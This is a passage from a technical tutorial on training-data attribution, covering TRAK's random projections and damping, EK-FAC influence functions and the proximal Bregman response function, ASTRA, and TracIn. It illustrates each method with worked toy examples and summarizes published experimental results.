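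When a test gradient is unrelated to the training data, its coefficients arise only by chance. If all projected gradients are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the expected sum of the squared coefficients is k/(n − k − 1). For n = 50,000, the expected sum is 0.67 at k = 20,000, 4.0 at k = 40,000 and 49 at k = 49,000. For a training example, the sum of the squared coefficients is its leverage, which can't exceed 1.

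Increasing the projection dimension k therefore separates matching from unrelated gradients better at first, but adds noise as k approaches n. Uneven curvature should make the estimate start to get worse at a smaller k, because the extra dimensions also include nearly flat directions, where the inverse magnifies every error.

### Projecting the two-group example

In the two-group example the gradients have only two dimensions, so the smallest possible projection has k = 1. The test point has the gradient feature (1, 1). With P = (1, −1)ᵀ it projects to 1 − 1 = 0, and every training example gets a score of zero. Other choices of P give different answers for the two kinds of negative example:

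| P | A, label −1 | B, label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix | −0.070 | −0.045 |
| (1, 1)ᵀ | −0.047 | −0.060 |
| (2, −1)ᵀ | −0.023 | +0.015 |
| (1, −1)ᵀ | 0 | 0 |

The projection (2, −1)ᵀ gives group B's negatives scores with the wrong sign. The projection (1, 1)ᵀ happens to rank the two kinds of negative in the order of their true effects, although the unprojected TRAK score ranks them in the wrong order.

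Averaging over many random projections removes these accidents. If P has independent normal entries, its direction is uniformly distributed, and the average of P(PᵀCP)⁻¹Pᵀ for C with diagonal entries 10 and 20 has the diagonal entries

1/(10 + √200) ≈ 0.0414 and 1/(20 + √200) ≈ 0.0293,

with zeros elsewhere. This is exactly the inverse of C + λI with λ = √200 ≈ 14.1. So the averaged score is the score we would get with no projection and a damping of 14.1. The negatives in groups A and B get −0.029 and −0.026.

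In this example, an ensemble of random projections is a form of damping. Something similar should hold in higher dimensions, because projection and damping both reduce the sum of the leverages. A small k would then correspond to strong damping and a large k to weak damping, which may also explain why the LDS rises and then falls as k grows. If this is right, adding explicit damping should improve the LDS at large k.

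### How damping changes the required size

Under damping, Hu and colleagues find that the necessary k depends on the effective dimension of C,

d_λ = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ),

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of C. A direction with curvature 100λ counts as 0.99, one with curvature λ as 0.5 and one with curvature λ/100 as 0.01. In the two-group example with λ = √200, the effective dimension is 0.41 + 0.59 = 1, the same as k.

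They prove that a projection size of order d_λ/ε², plus a term for the probability of failure, keeps the error for all gradients in the range of C below

ε √(gᵀC⁻¹g) √(g′ᵀC⁻¹g′),

where C⁻¹ stands for the pseudoinverse if C is singular. The flat directions no longer matter because λ dominates the curvature there both before and after projection. For some matrices, Gaussian projections of a smaller order fail with constant probability, so the dependence on d_λ can't be improved in general.

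The guarantee is weaker than it looks for the scores that matter, because it bounds the error relative to the two examples' undamped similarities to themselves, not their similarity to each other. If the self-similarities are near 1, as they are for training examples in a large network, ε must be below 0.01 to resolve a similarity of 0.01. The bound then requires k to be on the order of 10,000 times the effective dimension, though typical errors may be much smaller than this worst case.

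Projection can cause a separate error for test examples, whose gradients can have a component outside the span of the training gradients. This component contributes nothing in the exact formula, but a projection can mix it with directions inside the span. With one training gradient (1, 0) and a test gradient (0, 1), the exact similarity is zero, but P = (1, 1)ᵀ maps both gradients to 1 and makes the similarity 1. Hu and colleagues call this leakage and show that it shrinks like 1/√k. Their bound requires k to be at least of the order of the rank, even with damping, so a small effective dimension doesn't reduce the k it requires.

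The experiments are more encouraging. They used empirical Fisher matrices from three image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, and five projections per setting. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension d_λ was far below 5,000 for moderate damping. Once k reached about d_λ, the error of the projected values began to fall, and leakage also fell quickly.

A small projection error did not guarantee a high LDS. Very strong damping makes the projected and unprojected scores agree almost perfectly because it removes most of the curvature information from both. The best LDS usually came from an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using a large projection and a small validation set to choose λ, then finding the k that this λ requires. A k between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough for an LDS close to the best.

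### Choosing the damping in practice

TRAK applies no damping by default (λ = 0). Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at large k to this default, because tuning λ reversed their poor results at k = 8,192. They took their datasets from dattri, a data attribution library. If their training sets had 5,000 examples, like those in the dattri settings Hu and colleagues used, k would exceed n and the undamped matrix would be singular.

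They also give a theoretical reason to avoid λ = 0. For influence functions with an empirical Fisher matrix, they prove that increasing λ from zero over some small range raises a version of the LDS based on ordinary correlation. The result holds for most test examples and assumes, among other things, that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is very small.

Their rule for choosing λ without retraining depends only on the trained model. For a test gradient g, they compute

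tₘ = gᵀ(C + λI)⁻ᵐ C g for m = 1, 2 and 3,

and then ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), which always lies between 0 and 1. When λ is much larger than the curvature, all directions receive the same treatment and ξ is close to 1. When λ is small and the curvature is very uneven, the flattest directions dominate t₃ and ξ is close to 0. They choose the λ for which ξ, averaged over test examples, is nearest to 0.5. The threshold is empirical, and 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well.

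On image classifiers and a music model, this rule generally gave TRAK a much better LDS than λ = 0, and often came close to the best LDS. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. A λ that works for one projection size can't simply be reused for another. When the entries of P are standard normal, projection multiplies a gradient's squared length by about k, so the same λ damps less when k is larger.

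Damping can change what an attribution appears to show. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) applied a version of TRAK built on loss gradients to a three-stage music generator. For each generated piece, they took the 300 highest-scoring training tracks and measured how much these tracks resembled one another compared with random groups of 300. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, with a positive value meaning that the tracks were more alike than the random groups.

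In the generator's last stage, which adds fine acoustic detail, the harmonic similarity at λ = 0 was −5.52 with 2,048 dimensions and −5.70 with 4,096. At every λ tested from 0.01 to 100, it was between +1.25 and +1.31. With 4,096 dimensions, the values for rhythm and timbre also changed from negative to positive. In the two earlier stages, harmonic similarity was negative at every λ.

This stage had about a million training segments, so k was far from n. The sharp change between 0 and 0.01, followed by almost none up to 100, suggests instead that the matrix had a few nearly flat directions and that any damping was enough to suppress them. We can't tell from even a large change like this which scores are more accurate, since influential tracks need not resemble one another. The scores also depended only partly on the generated piece. At the setting Han and colleagues chose for their main results,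 the score profiles of different pieces had an average absolute correlation of 0.64. Much of the reversal may therefore concern one group of tracks that ranked highly for many pieces.

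## EK-FAC influence functions: a layer-by-layer curvature matrix

TRAK makes its curvature matrix small by reducing every gradient to k numbers. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the gradients at full length and restricts the form of the matrix instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million.

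They start from the damped score

g(z)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. They split the model at the logits, so G includes the covariance among the wrong classes that TRAK's margin split leaves out.

### One block per layer

G has an entry for every pair of parameters. EK-FAC keeps only the entries for pairs within the same layer, which leaves one square block per layer and zeros everywhere else. The inverse then consists of the inverted blocks, so the influence score is a sum of one score per layer. Grosse and colleagues use these per-layer scores to locate influence inside a network, and find that on average it is spread about evenly over the layers.

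Setting the blocks between layers to zero discards the layers' overlap. In a chain of two weights, f = w₂w₁x, with w₁ = w₂ = x = 1, raising either weight changes the output in the same way, and the pseudoinverse of the full matrix counts this shared direction once. When each weight has its own block, both contribute the full amount, so the similarity gᵀC⁻¹g doubles. In a real network the overlap differs between examples, so the factor varies and can change the ranking, which a constant factor would not.

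Even a single block is too large to store. In BERT-base, one weight matrix in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs, so it has 2.4 million weights and its block has 5.6 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues work with a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and hold the attention weights and embeddings fixed.

### Two small matrices for each block

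A layer with M inputs and P outputs multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, giving s = Wa. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product δaᵀ, so M + P numbers determine all MP entries.

Stacking the columns of δaᵀ into one vector gives a ⊗ δ. Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry x of the left-hand matrix with x times the whole right-hand matrix. The outer product of a ⊗ δ with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ, and the layer's block of G is the sum of these terms over the training set, or n times their average.

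Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC as a way to train networks faster. It replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

n E[aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ] ≈ n A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ].

This is exact if the inputs and the output gradients are independent. They usually aren't, because the input largely determines the model's confidence, which determines the size of the gradient. With this approximation, the BERT layer needs only a 768 × 768 matrix and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, however many examples went into the averages.

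To match the Gauss–Newton matrix, EK-FAC has to compute δ from labels sampled from the model's predictions. Some implementations use the training labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, does this, and it needs only the ranking of the training sentences.

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. So if we arrange a layer's gradient as a P × M matrix V, we can apply the inverse block by computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹ and dividing by n.

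### Re-estimating the eigenvalues

The eigendecompositions of A and S are A = Q_A D_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S D_S Q_Sᵀ, where the columns of each Q are eigenvectors and each D is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, and its eigenvalues are the products of their eigenvalues. The M + P eigenvalues of A and S therefore determine all MP eigenvalues of the K-FAC approximation.

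George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep the eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each one separately:

Λᵢⱼ = n E[(Q_Sᵀ δaᵀ Q_A)ᵢⱼ²].

These numbers are the diagonal of the true block in K-FAC's eigenbasis. No other diagonal in that basis is closer to the true block in the Frobenius norm, which adds up the squared errors of all entries. The off-diagonal errors are the same for every diagonal, and this one makes the diagonal errors zero. EK-FAC is therefore at least as accurate as K-FAC in this norm, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out.

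That guarantee doesn't apply to the inverse. Estimating an eigenvalue of 0.02 as 0.01 hardly affects the norm, but it doubles that direction's weight in the score.

The correction is especially useful in transformers. The gradient of an MLP weight matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each token, so the derivation above doesn't directly apply. The curvature of a sequence of T tokens is T times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent, and T² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues used 512-token sequences, for which the two cases differ by a factor of 512, and they expect real directions to lie at different points in between. They compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure Λ with the full gradients, summed over tokens.

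### Applying the inverse

For each test example and each layer, the computation never forms the block itself:

1. Arrange the test gradient as a P × M matrix V.
2. Rotate it into the eigenbasis by computing Q_Sᵀ V Q_A.
3. Divide each entry by the matching Λᵢⱼ + λ.
4. Rotate the result back by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.
5. Take its dot product with the loss gradient of every training example, and add up the layers.

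The version that Grosse and colleagues print has the transposes reversed, given how they define the eigenvectors. The eigendecompositions take on the order of M³ + P³ operations but are needed only once per model. After that, processing each test gradient takes about M²P + MP² operations.

Damping is easy in this form because adding λI to a matrix adds λ to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. This has a large effect when the curvature is very uneven. If one direction in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.01, the mean is about 1 and λ is about 0.1. Damping then reduces the ratio of their curvatures from 10,000 to about 900.

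For the 24 MLP weight matrices of BERT-base, without biases, the storage at four bytes per number would be:

| Curvature matrix | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton matrix | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 petabytes |
| Exact blocks | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 530 terabytes |
| EK-FAC | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 1.2 GB |
| TRAK, k = 4,000 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 0.06 GB |
| TRAK, k = 20,000 | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 1.6 GB |

EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers for a layer with MP weights, so its storage grows with the network, while the size of TRAK's matrix depends only on k. At these sizes, storing either matrix is manageable, but the training gradients take far more space. For 50,000 examples, the projected gradients at k = 4,000 take 0.8 GB, while the full MLP gradients would take about 11 TB.

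Grosse and colleagues therefore recomputed the training gradients instead of storing them. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they searched only part of it. In some experiments they used word overlap to select 10,000 candidate sequences for each query. In others they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, computing each sequence's gradient once for many queries. To fit hundreds of queries in memory, they compressed each processed test gradient to a rank-32 matrix, which changed the scores very little.

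### What the score estimates before convergence

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum, which language models don't reach. Bae and colleagues found a different objective that the trained parameters θˢ do minimize, even if training stopped early. With the margin as the output and ℓ(f) = log(1 + exp(−f)) as the loss, it is

Σⱼ [ℓ(fⱼ) − ℓ(fⱼˢ) − ℓ′(fⱼˢ)(fⱼ − fⱼˢ)] − ε ℓ(fᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

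Here fⱼˢ is the margin of training example j at θˢ, and ε is the fraction of zᵢ's weight that we remove. Each bracketed term is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old margin fⱼˢ. It is zero at the old margin and positive elsewhere, since the loss is convex. When ε = 0, θˢ minimizes the objective. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) maps each ε to the parameters that minimize this objective.

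The damped score follows from two derivatives. The gradient of a bracket is (ℓ′(fⱼ) − ℓ′(fⱼˢ)) gⱼ, which is zero at θˢ. Differentiating again gives

ℓ″(fⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ + (ℓ′(fⱼ) − ℓ′(fⱼˢ)) ∇²fⱼ,

and at θˢ the term with the network's second derivatives vanishes. The Hessian of the new objective is therefore exactly G + λI, and the optimal parameters move at the rate

dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

Multiplying by the test gradient gives the rate at which the test margin changes as we remove zᵢ. An attribution score measures the output with zᵢ minus the output without it, so we reverse the sign. Since ∇L(zᵢ) = −(1 − pᵢ) gᵢ, the result is the damped score. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this score as the exact influence for a different object. Here the Gauss–Newton matrix no longer approximates a Hessian, and the remaining approximation is extrapolating the slope at ε = 0 to ε = 1.

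The PBRF describes what happens if we raise the loss on one example while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their original values. For the usual classification loss, the bracketed expression amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

In the two-group example, where the model is linear and fully trained, the tangent terms cancel. Without damping, the PBRF is then the same as refitting without the example. But suppose training had stopped when group B's parameter was 1 instead of 2.197. For a removed example from group B, the effects on the test margin would be:

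| Removed example | Training to the optimum without it | PBRF (λ = 0) | Influence score (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, label +1 | −1.140 | +0.071 | +0.068 |
| B, label −1 | −1.890 | −0.206 | −0.186 |

Training to the optimum makes the positive example appear to lower the margin, because most of the change comes from the extra training. The PBRF removes the effect of that training and recovers the correct sign.

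Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three kinds of ground truth for five networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured the change in test loss. The estimates had a rank correlation between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 with retraining from the trained parameters, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF.

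Grosse and colleagues also used the PBRF as their ground truth, on small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA, an iterative solver that must restart for every test example and may take thousands of steps. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients.

These results are good evidence that the computation is accurate, but weaker evidence that it measures what users care about, because the PBRF was constructed around the estimate. Very strong damping, for example, would make the estimate and the PBRF agree almost perfectly by keeping the parameters from moving. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF captures real training, and they expect it to miss major reorganizations inside a network.

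### The two-group example as one layer

The two-group model is a single linear layer with two inputs and one output, so splitting by layer loses nothing. One third of the inputs are (1, 0) and two thirds are (0, 1), so A is diagonal with entries 1/3 and 2/3. S is a single number, the average of p(1 − p):

S = (10 × 0.21 + 20 × 0.09)/30 = 0.13.

K-FAC's curvatures are therefore 30 × 1/3 × 0.13 = 1.3 for group A and 30 × 2/3 × 0.13 = 2.6 for group B, while the true values are 2.1 and 1.8. K-FAC uses the average weight, 0.13, for every example, so its matrix is proportional to the gradient Gram matrix with entries 10 and 20. Its scores are thus a multiple of TRAK's scores without R and rank the negatives in the same wrong order.

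EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A, which are the two axes, and measures the curvature along each. This gives 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 and 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, the exact Hessian:

| Removed example | Exact effect | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.154 | +0.231 | +0.143 |
| A, label −1 | −0.405 | −0.538 | −0.333 |
| B, label +1 | +0.057 | +0.038 | +0.056 |
| B, label −1 | −0.693 | −0.346 | −0.500 |

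EK-FAC is exact only because the true curvature matrix happens to have the same eigenvectors as A. We can change this by recoding the inputs, so that group B has the input (1, 1) instead of (0, 1) and the test point is (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The model can still produce the same margins, so the exact effects and the exact influence function don't change. K-FAC's scores don't change either. But the eigenvectors of A now differ from those of the Hessian, and EK-FAC gives −0.474 and −0.490 for the two kinds of negative, which is still the right order but only by a small margin.

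### Which approximation costs the most

*Better Hessians Matter* tests the sequence of approximations on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. These run from the Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix, then to one exact block per layer, then to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. The networks are MLPs with tanh activations, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. The LDS for each setting uses about 5,000 retrained networks, 50 for each of 100 random halves of the data. The inverse is computed without damping, leaving out eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻⁴ in absolute value.

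More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS, in the order one would expect, with the Hessian only slightly ahead of the Gauss–Newton matrix in many settings. The abstract attributes most of the loss to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. This fits the errors in the matrices: replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC caused the largest share of the total error in six of the eight settings. But it caused the largest share of the LDS loss in only two of them. For networks with 16 units per layer, the total loss from the Hessian to K-FAC divides as follows:

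| Network | Hessian to Gauss–Newton | Gauss–Newton to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |

The approximation that does the most damage changes during training. Early on, dropping the network's second derivatives does the most, although it accounts for only 3.5% of the matrix error. After 1,000 epochs it hardly matters, and separating the layers does the most damage. Each step's damage is measured as a share of the total difference between the methods, which is much smaller late in training than early on. These shares are also quite uncertain for deep and briefly trained networks, so small differences between them mean little.

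EK-FAC gets worse with depth because the curvature between layers grows and the Kronecker eigenvectors agree less with the true ones. Re-estimating the eigenvalues can't fix either problem.

Using tanh may overstate the error from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. In those networks, the second derivatives of the output with respect to any single layer's weights are zero, so the two matrices have the same diagonal blocks. Dropping the second derivatives therefore adds no error once only those blocks are kept.

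Evidence from larger models is limited and mixed. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which applies EK-FAC to models that process images and text, reports cosine similarities of 0.997 to 0.9996 between EK-FAC and the exact curvature, but only in test settings small enough to form the full matrix. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC. This doesn't directly contradict the digit experiments, because the study compressed the gradients before fitting K-FAC and tested whether high-scoring sentences contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, rather than whether the scores predicted the outcome of retraining.

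### Using EK-FAC as a starting point

EK-FAC's accuracy is fixed once we've fitted it, and more computation doesn't improve it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, remove this limit with a method called ASTRA. Let P be the EK-FAC matrix and v the current estimate of (G + λI)⁻¹g(z). ASTRA repeats the update

v ← v + α (P + λI)⁻¹ [g(z) − (G + λI)v],

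where α is a step size. The bracket is the error that remains in the equation we want to solve. The product Gv can be estimated from small batches of data without forming G. Starting from v = 0 with α = 1, one update gives the ordinary EK-FAC estimate, and further updates correct it.

EK-FAC is already exact in the original two-group example, so we use K-FAC's matrix for P to show the effect of the updates. The scores for the negatives in groups A and B are −0.538 and −0.346 after one update, −0.207 and −0.453 after two, and −0.363 and −0.499 after five. They approach the influence function's values of −0.333 and −0.500, and are in the right order from the second update on.

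In the experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 updates. The largest gain came on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, where an ensemble using ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC needs extra assumptions there and makes more errors for ASTRA to correct. ASTRA still approximates the damped Gauss–Newton score, so it can't recover what the Gauss–Newton approximation or the damping leaves out.

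The same experiments show why plain iterative solvers often do badly. Stopping one after J updates acts like additional damping of about 1/(αJ), which mostly affects the flat directions. On two image datasets, restricting the solution to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. Hu and colleagues conclude that damping makes it safe to discard low-curvature directions. The two results are compatible because Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used a damping of only 10⁻⁴ in this test, so many fairly flat directions still mattered.

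*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) combines EK-FAC with TRAK's idea of storing short gradients. It projects training gradients onto a subspace chosen with EK-FAC, rescales them so that a dot product already includes the inverse curvature, and stores each coordinate as a single bit. Hu and colleagues' theory covers projection combined with K-FAC, but its proofs do not hold with EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction.

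### EK-FAC in the common template

In the template g(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × wᵢ, EK-FAC influence functions use unprojected gradients, all taken from the final checkpoint. C is the damped, block-by-block approximation to the Gauss–Newton matrix, and wᵢ is 1 − pᵢ when each example has one label and the margin is the output.

Grosse and colleagues measure influence on the log-probability of a completion instead of on a margin. For a single prediction, using the log-probability multiplies the test gradient by 1 − p and leaves the ranking of the training examples unchanged. For a completion of many tokens, it gives more weight to the tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

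The basic method doesn't divide by the leverage denominator or by the length of the gradients, so its scores keep their units. For a score of 1, the method predicts that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the completion's probability by e, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the language models that Grosse and colleagues studied.

Sindlinger and colleagues normalized the processed gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones couldn't dominate. But in their tests on factual knowledge, 22% of the top-ranked training sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They attribute this to the normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

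## TracIn: summing gradient products along training

EK-FAC mainly approximates an inverse curvature matrix at the end of training. TracIn uses no such matrix and instead measures changes in loss during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a training example's influence on a test example as the total amount by which the test example's loss fell whenever training used that training example.

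### From loss changes to gradient products

Suppose that each step t of gradient descent uses a single training example and moves the parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. The idealized score of zᵢ adds up the changes in test loss over the steps that used zᵢ:

Σₜ [L(z; θₜ) − L(z; θₜ₊₁)].

Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Every step belongs to exactly one example, so when we add up the scores of the whole training set, the intermediate losses cancel:

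Σᵢ score(z, zᵢ) = L(z; θ₀) − L(z; θ_T).

The training examples' scores therefore sum exactly to the total loss reduction. Mucsányi and colleagues compare this with Integrated Gradients, which similarly divides a prediction among the features of an input.

This version is impractical because we would have to choose the test example before training. It also fails for batches, since there is no obvious way to split one joint change in loss among several examples. A first-order approximation solves the batch problem. If the step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ), with learning rate ηₜ, then

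L(z; θₜ) − L(z; θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ)·∇L(zᵢ; θₜ),

with an error of order ηₜ². For a batch of b examples, the update averages b gradients, so the right-hand side becomes a sum with one term for each example, divided by b. On a small MNIST network, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between these sums and the actual changes in test loss at individual steps.

The first-order version still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved checkpoints:

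score(z, zᵢ) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ)·∇L(zᵢ; θₜ), where t runs over the checkpoints.

This treats every example as if training had visited it once at each checkpoint. The scores add up to roughly the total loss reduction, but only if, between checkpoints, training visits each example once and keeps the learning rate constant.

The step-by-step version can give identical examples different scores just because of the order in which training visits them. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1 and visits two identical positives from group B of the two-group example, one after the other. The first raises the test margin by 0.500 and the second by only 0.378. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version, TracInCP, avoids this by giving identical examples the same score, which is closer to their expected influence over random orders.

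TracInCP needs one gradient per training example at each checkpoint. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) limits this computation by using three checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids extra passes over the data by recording the per-example gradients that training already computes.

### TracIn in the common template

To explain the margin instead of the test loss, we replace the test example's loss gradient with its gradient feature. Since ∇L(zᵢ) = −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ, the score becomes

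Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(z)ᵀ gₜ(zᵢ) (1 − pₜ,ᵢ),

where the subscript t marks values at checkpoint t. This is the common template with the identity as its curvature matrix, summed over checkpoints with the learning rates as weights.

For the two-group example, take one checkpoint at θ = 0 and one at the optimum, both with η = 0.1. At θ = 0 every example has p = ½ and contributes 0.05 in one direction or the other. At the optimum, the contributions depend on how well the model fits each example:

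| Example | Exact effect | Margin, at θ = 0 | Margin, at the optimum | Margin, total | Test loss, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.154 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.0264 |
| A, label −1 | −0.405 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.0282 |
| B, label +1 | +0.057 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.0255 |
| B, label −1 | −0.693 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.0291 |

The margin scores rank all four kinds of example correctly, partly because the two groups have nearly equal curvatures. But the scores differ far too little in size. Removing a negative from group B has 12 times the effect of removing a positive, while its score is only 2.3 times as large.

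The scores for the test loss are almost equal in size. Each checkpoint's term is now also multiplied by 1 − p for the test example, which falls from 1/2 at θ = 0 to 1/22 at the optimum, where the test margin is log 21. For a negative in group A, the optimum contributes 58% of the margin score but only 11% of the loss score, so most of the loss score comes from the checkpoint at θ = 0, before the model has learned anything.

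Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, rather than at the start of training, when it fluctuates, or after convergence, when its gradients are tiny. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final checkpoint did.

### Dividing up the past

TracIn describes the training run that took place and doesn't estimate what would happen if we retrained without an example. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) calls this a credit-assignment question rather than a counterfactual one.

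The two questions have different answers if we keep running gradient descent on all 30 examples after reaching the optimum. The parameters no longer move, because the gradients cancel, but with η = 0.1 each further step still adds 0.03 to the margin score of every positive in group A and subtracts 0.07 from that of every negative. These changes sum to zero over the group (7 × 0.03 − 3 × 0.07 = 0), so the scores still correctly divide up a total change of zero. But each example's score, read as an estimate of its individual effect, grows without limit while the model stays the same.

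Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out what a retraining estimate needs. If omitting an example shifts the parameters by a small vector δ, the gradient at the next step changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss at that step. The update partly corrects the shift, leaving (I − ηH)δ. An omission at step t therefore passes through one such factor for every later step:

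Σₜ ηₜ g_T(z)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) gₜ(zᵢ) (1 − pₜ,ᵢ).

TracIn leaves these factors out. It also takes the test gradient at each checkpoint instead of at the end of training. In the two-group example at the optimum, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.79 in group A and 0.82 in group B. For a negative in each group, the scores from further steps at the optimum are:

| Further steps | A, TracIn | A, with the factors | B, TracIn | B, with the factors |
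|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 | −0.070 | −0.09 | −0.090 |
| 10 | −0.70 | −0.302 | −0.90 | −0.431 |
| 50 | −3.50 | −0.333 | −4.50 | −0.500 |

With the factors included, the scores converge to the influence function. In general, K steps along a direction with constant curvature σ give that direction the weight

[1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ] / σ.

This weight is about ηK in a very flat direction and approaches 1/σ in a steep one. TracIn uses ηK everywhere, so it overstates the steep directions by a factor of about ηKσ. Bae, Lin and colleagues note that 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK), behaves much like the exact weight. Their analysis thus gives a damped influence function, and TracIn corresponds to damping far larger than any curvature.

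Pruthi and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that leave-one-out effects understate the importance of duplicates and that influence functions assume training has reached an optimum.

Copying group A a thousand times shows the force of the first argument. The exact effect of removing one of its negatives shrinks from −0.405 to −0.0003, although the 3,000 negatives together still have a large effect. TracIn still gives each of them a score 0.12/0.14 times that of a negative in group B. That score is sensible for crediting all contributors, but it is wrong by a factor of about 2,000 for deciding which single example to remove.

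Neither argument rules out counterfactual estimates in general. Removing groups of examples, or averaging over random subsets as the LDS does, accounts for the influence of duplicates. The formula with the (I − ηH) factors doesn't require the model to be at an optimum. Bae, Lin and colleagues turned it into a practical method called SOURCE, which estimates the factors with EK-FAC at six checkpoints and so takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. They also found that an accurate Hessian matters for good results, whereas an earlier method, Hydra, had set the Hessian in these factors to zero.

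Mucsányi and colleagues defend TracIn on the more basic ground that, for someone debugging a dataset, agreement with retraining is only a proxy for whether the scores help to find faults. That argument is reasonable for finding bad labels, where a person can inspect the results. It doesn't apply to people who delete data based on the scores, because they need to know the effect of the deletion.

### What the missing inverse does

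TracIn keeps the full weight of directions that many training examples share, whereas an inverse curvature matrix reduces it. Suppose a test gradient and a training gradient both have a component of 3 along a common direction with curvature 900, and a component of 1 along a rare direction with curvature 1. Their plain dot product is 9 + 1, so 90% of it comes from the common direction. With the inverse, the product is 9/900 + 1, or 0.01 + 1, so 99% comes from the rare direction. This helps explain why removing the inverse from TRAK cut its LDS from 0.499 to 0.056.

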